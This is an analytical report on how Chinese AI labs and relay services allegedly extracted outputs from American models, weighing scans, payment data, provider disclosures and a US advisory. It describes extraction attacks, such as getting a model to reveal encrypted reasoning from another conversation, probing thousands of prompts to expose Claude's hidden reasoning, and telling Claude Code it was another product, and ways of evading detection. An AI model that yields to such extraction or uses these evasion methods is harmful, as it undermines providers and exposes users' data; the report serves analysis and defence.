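In another experiment, Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays, which other people found and built into working supply chains. About 2 billion tokens passed through, from 440 coding sessions on 398 projects or computers, and the traffic exposed 99 passwords and keys. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without approval. The customers had connected to some other service and had no way of knowing that their code was passing through the researchers' relays, which an attacker could also have set up.

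A customer can block some attacks with a filter that allows downloads only from approved sources. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory tests, such a filter stopped every ordinary injected command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. Crosley reports that the researchers want providers to sign their responses so the customer's software can detect changes. A signature would not stop a relay from reading a password sent to the model.

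### Scanning the internet for relays

Team Cymru, a company that sells information about network threats, searched for servers running known relay software. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days, and the number later grew to more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026). Of the first 10,867 servers, 9,456 ran sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. The same developer publishes both programs free on GitHub.

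No hosting company had more than about 11% of the servers, which were spread over 457 networks, so a crackdown by one or two hosts would leave most relays running. The software is more concentrated, but closing its GitHub page would leave in place more than 8,000 copies made by other users. The software's 26 commercial sponsors include 15 sellers of model access, seven sellers of home internet addresses that disguise where traffic comes from, and two account sellers.

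The scan counts servers, so it doesn't show how many businesses or customers there are. One operator can run many servers, and some Chinese developers run a relay only for themselves. Liu and colleagues used the same two programs for some of their decoys, and a scan could count servers like those too. The rise to 80,000 may partly result from more searching. But the scan would miss any relay that ran unfamiliar software or hid behind another service.

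Over eight days in late August, Team Cymru also saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong send about 14 terabytes to 304 relays in the United States and receive more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes. Even if all 17 were among the 304, their uploads would equal less than 1% of the 14 terabytes that customers sent. The rest presumably went to other providers, cloud platforms or more relays.

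As plain English text, at four bytes per token, the 1.4 gigabytes would be about 350 million tokens. But an API often sends an answer a few words at a time, with technical labels around each piece. If the labels brought the total to 40 bytes per token, the download would contain only 35 million tokens. As a rough comparison, the decoy relays carried about 2 billion tokens in 13 gigabytes, according to Crosley, or 6.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the 1.4 gigabytes of answers from Anthropic would contain about 215 million tokens, which is probably too high because most of the decoys' traffic would have been prompts, which need fewer labels.

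At 5,000 tokens each, 35 to 350 million tokens would be 7,000 to 70,000 answers. This is comparable to the 10,000 problems in the experiments on reasoning traces and far short of a million-answer training set. A few hundred busy programmers could also produce this amount.

The 17 relays uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded, which Markovic says could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Ordinary coding agents would produce a similar ratio because, even with caching, they send the whole conversation again with every request. For example, an agent might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and add 2,000 at each step, 200 of them written by the model. After 50 requests, it would have uploaded 3.45 million tokens and downloaded 10,000, a ratio of 345 to 1. In bytes, the ratio could be from about 35 to 345, depending on how many labels the answers carry.

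Simple distillation would produce larger downloads than uploads, since someone collecting worked solutions might send a 200-token maths problem and get back 5,000 tokens. The ratio is therefore evidence against simple distillation as the main use of the 17 relays. But a programmer and a lab collecting records of an agent's work send the same kind of request, so the ratio doesn't show which of them is using a relay. Team Cymru could not read the prompts or answers and did not claim to have confirmed distillation.

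### Payments after new models appear

Payments might show who uses relays, but most of them are not public. Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools to governments and financial companies, surveyed 100 relay services. Its *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Payments through WeChat and Alipay leave no public record.

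The 40% figure is a share of services, not of income. A relay that accepts cryptocurrency may still get most of its income through Alipay, so the payments that Chainalysis can trace could be a small part of the market. Those payments may also come from unusual customers, such as people outside China or people with a particular reason to hide.

Chainalysis found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. It suggests that the buyers wanted quick access to the new capabilities, but acknowledges that its data can't confirm the cause. Its headline connects the market to a "distillation boom". An AI lab that wanted to copy a new model would have reason to buy early, but so would a programmer who wanted to use it. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how much each wallet spent and what its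 owner then asked the model. The ledger records only the payments, while the relay and the company that ran the model have the prompts.

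## What model providers and US agencies say they observed

A provider can see the text of each prompt, the answer, and the account that sent the prompt, none of which network scans or payment records show. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used such records in published reports of unauthorised distillation, and in September 2026 three US agencies named six Chinese companies. Outsiders can check very little of this, because the providers do not share the prompts and account details.

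### Three campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and its answer, though Anthropic doesn't define the term.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts gave Claude reasoning problems, had it grade answers against a marking scheme, and asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces something like a reasoning trace without revealing Claude's hidden one.

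Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for more than 3.4 million exchanges. It targeted Claude's skills in coding, data analysis, computer vision, and running agents that use tools or operate a computer. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

MiniMax accounted for most of the total, with more than 13 million exchanges about coding agents and tool use. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

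The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, for a total of 16 million. A coding agent that makes 50 requests per job would pass that average on its fourteenth job, which a busy programmer might reach in a week or two. A limit low enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would also stop many paying customers.

The number of requests per account varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were 500, each sent about 6,800 requests on average, ten times the overall average of 670. Anthropic also gives no start or end dates, and 670 requests in a day is much heavier use than 670 over six months.

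Anthropic says similarities between accounts revealed the campaigns. One example was a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. A single request like this is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 of them, each account would have sent only 100 on average, and a provider that examined accounts one at a time would probably miss the pattern.

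Repetition doesn't prove distillation either. An insurance company that uses Claude to summarise claims might send the same instructions a million times. But it would normally do so from its own account and would have no reason to spread the work over hundreds of accounts made to look unrelated.

Anthropic didn't say whether the relay network's more than 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000 it reported in February, which makes the February figures harder to interpret. If they are, many of the "fraudulent accounts" also served students and programmers with no connection to a lab, and Anthropic must have used some method it hasn't explained to decide which requests to count.

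### How Anthropic identified the labs

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a particular lab with high confidence. It relied on network addresses, metadata (information attached to a request, apart from the prompt), details of the servers involved, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same people on their platforms.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their requests, which suggests a single operator. But that operator could be a relay, whose customers could be anyone. A network address also doesn't show who is making the requests if they come through someone else's server.

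The metadata is more useful for identifying a lab. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The company doesn't say what the metadata contained. A staff email address would be much stronger evidence than a common first name. Even a certain match would show only that a lab's employee used Claude. To show that the lab trained a model on Claude's answers, Anthropic has to rely on what the prompts asked for.

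For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. Outsiders can check those plans but not the traffic.

Anthropic has published more detail about other kinds of misuse. Its September 2026 report listed web domains, a network address and app names for an operation that ran fake dating apps, so that other investigators could look for them. Anthropic published no such list for the distillation campaigns. It may have good reasons, since relays change addresses quickly and the details could help the labs avoid detection, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account.

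### Seven labs in September 2026

The September report covers campaigns that Anthropic had detected since February, and attributes them to seven labs:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned | What Anthropic says the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Collected reasoning for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Answered Kimi customers with Claude and saved exchanges |
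| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated | Answered some coding customers with Claude and collected reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days | Used Claude to clean reasoning traces and grade answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges |
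| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Ran a relay through a shell company |

The five counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. They cover different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the labs by activity. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks come to about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

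The number of requests per account also varied widely. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged about 11,000 requests each over ten days. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of only 56 per account. A provider that looked for heavy users might catch Zhipu but would probably miss Moonshot.

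Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a 10 June letter to two US senators. Anthropic said the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. These exchanges overlap with the 151 million, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

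They are also hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May or later, at least 122 million of the September total must have come between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, close to the peak rate. Either Alibaba greatly expanded its campaign after Anthropic reported it to the Senate, or Anthropic later found a lot of traffic it had missed. In either case, Anthropic seems to have had trouble stopping a campaign it already knew about.

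An exchange also doesn't necessarily produce a training example. Most of Zhipu's requests were for cleaning up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal software for developing models. An Alibaba engineer who uses Claude to fix a program breaks Anthropic's rules on who may use Claude, but isn't necessarily distilling anything. Anthropic describes all 151 million exchanges as distillation and doesn't say how it treated this other work.

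However, the labs' use of Claude in their own engineering may explain how Anthropic knows things that ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. Such code would have to specify where the training data was stored and might well name its source. If so, Anthropic could have learned about the purchased transcripts by reading SenseTime's instructions to Claude. This would be better evidence than a guess based on traffic patterns, but Anthropic hasn't said it found out this way.

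Anthropic's case against MiniMax looks weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection, and infers that the purpose was to collect conversations for training. It notes that the relay offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones. That is hardly suspicious by itself, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and use relays for the ones they can't. If MiniMax does own the relay, it could be collecting transcripts, making money from resale, or both.

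### Chinese services that answered with Claude

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek sold their own cheaper models but sometimes delivered Claude without telling the customer, the reverse of the usual model substitution.

DeepSeek's software looked for signs that a request came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and passed some of those requests to Claude Opus. These sessions are useful for training models for the same reasons as a relay's coding logs. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it forwarded and extracted reasoning from them for training.

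Anthropic can't see Kimi customers' screens, so it must have inferred that Moonshot passed Claude's answers on to them. It could have inferred this from long conversations, because each new request contains the earlier messages. If a person replies to something Claude wrote, that person has evidently read it. Anthropic says it found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to customers. Xiaomi saved customers' requests to its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude afterwards.

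Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi models, so customers who saved answers from its hosted service could test the claim about the company by comparing those answers with the published model's. They could use the statistical tests that researchers have used on relays. It would be hard to find customers whose requests Moonshot had forwarded, since it forwarded only some of them.

The arrangement exposed those customers' private text to companies they had never dealt with. Anthropic gives several examples. One user, who it thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, asked what they believed was Kimi to analyse one person's movements using video records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing credentials for a Russian government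 database.

Western customers may have been affected too. Many of the exchanges that reached Claude came from people who used the Chinese models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A request to a Chinese model bought from an aggregator might have passed through the aggregator, Xiaomi and a relay before reaching Anthropic. The exchanges were in at least a dozen languages and included names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Anthropic says it has no indication that Xiaomi's traffic exposed data belonging to Americans.

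Anthropic could give these examples only because it had kept the customers' text and its staff had examined it. That was presumably necessary to investigate the campaigns, but it means investigators at an American company also saw the text.

### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to TechInformed.

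In September 2026, OpenAI gave more detail about a separate campaign. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators got the models to reproduce the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database of conversations.

The weakness was in how a provider keeps a model's reasoning hidden between requests. A model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the provider gives the customer's software an encrypted copy that only the provider can open. The software returns it with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, some operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to reveal its contents. Anthropic accused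 Moonshot and DeepSeek of using essentially the same method on Claude.

OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, sent by more than 4,000 users, with sharp increases on 24 and 25 July. It says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Users sent at most four requests each on average, so a volume limit would have done little to stop them, but the requests were recognisable by their content.

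Even a campaign this small could collect enough reasoning traces to improve another model. If all 16,000 suspicious requests that OpenAI reported had succeeded, the operators would have had more traces than the 10,000 that improved some student models in the R1 experiments, and the traces would have come from a stronger teacher model. But OpenAI says only that the requests attempted extraction, and gives no success rate.

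OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign, but didn't say that Moonshot ordered it. OpenAI wasn't sure that all the operators were working together, and didn't say how many of the 4,000 users were connected to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

Independent research shows that someone could have used the method in July, but it doesn't show who did. According to Tom's Hardware, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August, describes how researchers gave encrypted reasoning from the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies in early July. The weaker models wrote it out as ordinary text. The same attacks no longer worked after the researchers reported the problem.

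Anthropic and OpenAI both accuse people at Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning at around the same time. Accusations from two companies with separate logs are stronger evidence than an accusation from one. However, the providers share information about distillation, and neither has said how much its conclusions depend on tips from the other.

Google has published less about who was responsible. TechInformed mentions a Google report on a campaign of 100,000 prompts, slightly smaller than DeepSeek's first campaign against Claude and much smaller than Alibaba's. In her Senate testimony, Toner cites the same report as part of what she calls strong evidence that Chinese firms distil American models. Later disclosures have strengthened that evidence.

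### The agencies' list of six companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA released a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its number is AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out what they say about each company:

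| Company | American models allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 previews; GPT-4 variants and GPT-5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work and agents, for models including V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, and other Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agents in Qwen |
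| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | Its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 variants | Coding and agents in Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Five of the six also appear among Anthropic's seven. The agencies add StepFun and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

Some of the advisory repeats Anthropic's earlier February disclosure, including the claims that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours and that DeepSeek asked models to narrate the reasoning behind finished answers. On such points, the two accounts are probably not independent evidence.

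The agencies also say that StepFun spread its requests over a pool of employees' accounts, and that MiniMax tried to persuade Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Neither claim appears in Anthropic's two disclosures, so the agencies must have had another source. They may have drawn on intelligence work or on private reports from providers.

Nearly every model in the DeepSeek row came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025. Only the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have helped train the original V3 and R1. The newer models could have contributed to later updates.

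The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is more puzzling. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. But Anthropic's September report, published two days after the advisory, describes only one distillation case involving Fable, and that case concerns Zhipu. The report says Zhipu gave up on Fable after running into its restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Nearly all the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus.

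Moonshot would also have had little time to distill Fable 5, which came out in June, because it was already denying in July that it had created K3 by distillation. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that the public couldn't use Fable for part of that period because Anthropic withdrew it after new government restrictions. A lab could still have used a few weeks' worth of answers in the last stage of training, as MiniMax's quick switch in February suggests. The agencies may also know about accounts that Anthropic did not find or chose not to describe. Until the agencies or Anthropic explain the discrepancy, this is among the less well-supported claims in the advisory.

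### Relays and "awareness" in the advisory

The agencies say the companies used relays alongside the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and third-party aggregators, and that traffic moved automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They describe central systems that chose the cheapest route for each request and removed identifying information. Relays were attractive because they were cheap and got round American and Chinese restrictions.

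According to Defense One, the agencies said aggregators "automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection". That may be true of some, but a licensed aggregator such as OpenRouter hides its customers only as a side effect of sending requests from its own account.

The agencies' account is difficult to compare with Team Cymru's scan. If Claude's answers to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba would have received about 3 billion tokens on its busiest day. That is more than eight times the highest estimate for what 17 relays downloaded from Anthropic over eight days in late August. Both accounts can be true, because they cover different dates and Anthropic says Alibaba disguised its traffic with home internet addresses. But the difference means that scanning for known relay software can miss most of a large campaign.

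The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence of state direction and that awareness is an inference. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also warns against treating awareness as control. The Chinese government could know about the practice simply because American companies have complained about it publicly since early 2025.

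Anthropic went further in its June letter, alleging that the Chinese government was complicit, according to Kundu. It made no such claim in its September account of distillation. The agencies used a weaker word, although they can collect intelligence that a company can't.

The leaked customer data gives some reason to doubt that the state closely controlled the labs. If officials had supervised Moonshot's and DeepSeek's methods in detail, they would probably not have let military surveillance records and police software reach an American company. They could still have known in general that Chinese labs were copying American models.

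### How much copying explains

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic made a milder claim in February, saying that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. She said several other factors were at least as important, including Chinese scientists' real inventiveness and other kinds of theft.

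These positions are closer than they sound. A company can make distillation central to how it works and still get most of its model's ability from elsewhere. If it already has a good base model, enough chips and its own reinforcement learning, answers from American models may be the last thing it needs, and it will put a lot of effort into getting them. The laboratory experiments point this way, since the same teacher model's answers helped some student models a great deal and others hardly at all.

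The disclosures measure how much the labs took, but not how much they gained from it. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results, which only the labs are in a position to do. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can produce significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A substantial benefit is therefore plausible, but Anthropic's report gives no scores, and the student models Anthropic trained may have been unlike Qwen or Kimi.

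The labs' persistence also suggests that the data was useful to them. They kept opening accounts after bans, tested ways of extracting reasoning, and switched to new models within a day. One lab tried more than 12,000 different requests to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. But the data was cheap enough that, for a company of Alibaba's size, even a modest improvement would justify the expense. At 1,000 output tokens per answer and a round price of $20 per million tokens, all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $3 million, excluding input tokens. Through a relay, they could have cost a tenth of that.

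The agencies also say that the best-known figure in this debate, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3, is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. SecureWorld notes that the agencies provide no accounting of their own. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the omitted amount is probably small. A million long answers would cost about $100,000, which is less than 2% of $5.6 million. If they mean the cost of developing the models that generated the answers, the omitted amount could be enormous. But that would be a measure of how much DeepSeek benefited from other companies' research, and nobody has a good way to price that benefit.

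Toner testified before Anthropic reported the campaigns of May to July and before the agencies published their advisory. The larger numbers, and the new evidence that labs used Claude at several stages to grade answers, clean data and write training software, are reasons to think distillation matters more than it seemed to in April. But Toner's main point was that public information doesn't show how much difference distillation makes, and the new information doesn't show that either. She wanted US investigators to look for private emails and memos about the labs' plans, and to find out whether the companies coordinated with one another or with the government.

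### A mass market or a laboratory scheme

Qian argues that American officials mistake a mass market for a tool of Chinese labs. Lawfare likewise says that AI companies are only some of the customers who finance the trade.

Anthropic's evidence is consistent with this and in some ways supports it. Accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even the labs seem to have been customers of services that sold to anyone. SenseTime could buy transcripts only because intermediaries had kept the transcripts of ordinary users. A relay can be both a mass-market business and a source of training data, because its customers generate the data.

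If officials assume that every relay account belongs to a lab, they will overestimate the amount of distillation and may punish students for what companies did. Still, Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges to five labs. Nobody knows how many the rest of the market produced, so it isn't possible to say which group used Claude more.

### Interests and replies

The providers would benefit from having their claims believed, because rival models trained on their models' answers could take their customers. Anthropic has also tied the issue to policies it already supported. It argued in February that the campaigns showed the need for limits on chip exports, even though they made fast Chinese progress look like proof that those limits had failed. In its June letter, it asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip rules, penalise the labs and make it easier for American companies to share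 information.

That is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's interpretation of the campaigns, but a weaker reason to doubt that they happened. The disclosures also embarrass Anthropic, because they show that one company sent at least tens of millions of forbidden requests before Anthropic got the traffic under control. But a large number helps a company that is lobbying for government action, and an independent auditor with access to the logs could check how Anthropic arrived at it.

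Critics have also brought up the providers' own use of other people's work. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over lyrics it allegedly copied to train Claude. The dispute includes a claim for more than $3 billion over 20,000 songs, and Anthropic says its use was fair. This history makes it harder for Anthropic to present copying as obviously wrong, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba or Moonshot sent the requests.

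Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. In April, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. Neither reply deals with particular accounts, dates or models. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. A company facing possible sanctions would have reasons to keep quiet whether or not the accusations were true, so their silence is not an admission.

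In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot issued its denial before Anthropic and OpenAI published their September accounts, so it was not responding to them. The denial is also narrower than it may seem, because a lab that pre-trained its own model and then improved it with a few million of Claude's answers could honestly say that it had not created the model by distillation.

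## Licensed wrapper companies and the contracts that bind them

A company that sells a product built on someone else's model can collect the same material as a relay without opening false accounts. The provider knows who the company is and expects heavy traffic from it. A contract is the main thing that stops the company from training a rival model on that material. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to keep supplying coding tools that had competitors as buyers or customers.

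### What a coding tool learns from its users

A coding tool can record the prompts, files and answers that pass through any intermediary, and also what the user did next, such as keeping the suggested code, editing it, deleting it or asking again. The model's provider sees less of these later actions. It can tell that an answer failed if the user complains later in the same conversation, but if the user deletes the code and writes something better without mentioning it, the provider's records may not show that.

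The maker of a tool that offers several companies' models can also compare them. If users often give up on one model and get a working answer from another, the maker can see which kinds of task each model handles badly.

How much of this a tool stores depends on its settings and the toolmaker's agreement with the customer. A provider's promise to delete prompts covers only its own copy, so a customer who wants nothing kept needs the same promise from the toolmaker.

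Records of what users kept are valuable because they can train a reward model, which scores answers. Suppose a user rejects answer *A* and keeps answer *B*. The reward model gives them scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), and a standard formula turns the difference into a probability that the user prefers *B*:

*P*(*B* over *A*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)])

If *B* scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts users' choices as well as it can. The reward model can then grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning.

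Everyday programming is often harder to check automatically than the maths in the distillation experiments, because a program can pass its tests and still be clumsy or miss what the customer wanted. In those cases a developer can train on users' choices, but these are unreliable because people accept code with hidden bugs and reject good code when they change their minds.

If 100,000 people each judged 20 of a tool's answers a day, the toolmaker would collect 2 million of these records a day and, within a week, would pass the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. The tool's traffic would lack the warning signs that Anthropic described in that campaign and others, such as linked payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts, because the prompts would come from real users through an account that the provider had approved.

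### What the contracts can control

The providers' ban on training competing models applies most clearly to a toolmaker that trains a model to reproduce Claude's answers. If the toolmaker instead gives its users' prompts to an open-weight model and trains on that model's answers, it has copied nothing from Claude. A reward model is a less clear case, because it learns from people's judgments of Claude's answers but doesn't learn to write like Claude. Whether training one breaks the ban depends on the wording of the contract.

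Even a toolmaker that means to comply may have trouble separating code its customers wrote from code the provider's model wrote. A programmer who keeps a function written by GPT saves it in a project, where it looks like any other code. If the toolmaker later trains on that project, it trains partly on GPT's output.

Retention rules also affect what a provider can check. A provider that has kept a toolmaker's traffic could search it for passages that turn up in a suspicious new model, but it can't do this under zero data retention.

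OpenAI says it usually negotiates custom contracts with large partners, to make sure they follow its terms and to build in safety measures. Its contract with Cursor, a popular code editor, included a change-of-control clause that let OpenAI cancel within a limited period if someone bought Cursor. Such a clause matters because a takeover can give a rival control of the toolmaker's records without anyone breaking a rule. Cancelling stops new answers, but the buyer still gets the saved ones unless the contract also requires the toolmaker to delete them.

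### Windsurf, June 2025

Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying the coding tool for $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice and lost nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it bought directly from Anthropic, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*.

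Anthropic gave commercial reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. Neither he nor the spokesperson quoted by The American Bazaar accused Windsurf of copying Claude.

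The spokesperson said Windsurf's users could still reach Claude 4 with their own API keys. Customers who use their own keys pay Anthropic directly, but Windsurf's software still has to handle their prompts and the answers. If the software sent records back to Windsurf, a new owner could have read them whichever key the customer used. The arrangement would therefore have been a poor way to keep Claude's answers from OpenAI, and it makes more sense as a refusal to supply a competitor.

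OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Windsurf had lost most of its direct supply because of a takeover that never happened.

### xAI's programmers, January 2026

In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding inside Cursor. The journalist Kylie Robison obtained a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy "for all its major competitors". VentureBeat and Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* both rely on Robison's report, so they don't confirm it independently. Wu's description of the policy is also secondhand, since it came from Cursor.

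People familiar with the matter told VentureBeat that Anthropic had acted on its commercial terms. Anthropic probably needed Cursor's help with the block, because it would normally have seen Cursor's account rather than the individual programmers. A relay has no reason to give a provider this kind of help.

The memo describes xAI's staff using Claude to write code, but it doesn't show that they trained Grok, xAI's model, on the answers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suggests that Anthropic probably wanted to prevent distillation, but this is a guess about motive. Anthropic could also simply have objected to helping a competitor's engineers work faster. Wu expected losing access to Claude to make xAI's engineers less productive, but also to push the company to develop its own coding products and models.

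### Cursor and SpaceX, August to December 2026

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it already had but would not get new ones, including Astra.

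OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter had broken an agreement with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI linked the second claim to a Forbes report about xAI using OpenAI's data for distillation. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking its contract.

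Musk's admission is the best evidence of copying in any of these disputes. It makes OpenAI's distrust reasonable, since xAI, which had broken the rule, now belonged to Cursor's owner. But it doesn't show that anything leaked through Cursor. xAI could have collected OpenAI's answers from ordinary accounts, and OpenAI doesn't say in its notice how xAI got them. The Twitter example is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't say that the broken agreement was related to training a model.

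The long notice period also suggests that OpenAI did not see an emergency. It chose the latest date the contract allowed, 76 days away, to give developers time to adjust. During that time, OpenAI's existing models would keep answering Cursor's users while SpaceX owned the company. OpenAI withheld only its newest model, Astra, which it said gave it "a new level of accountability". That makes sense if OpenAI believed SpaceX could already have collected plenty of answers from the older models.

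According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff, either with their own API keys or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. As with Windsurf, these routes would not necessarily have kept the text from the editor's owner, but they would have changed who was responsible for the account and probably reduced the number of people using it.

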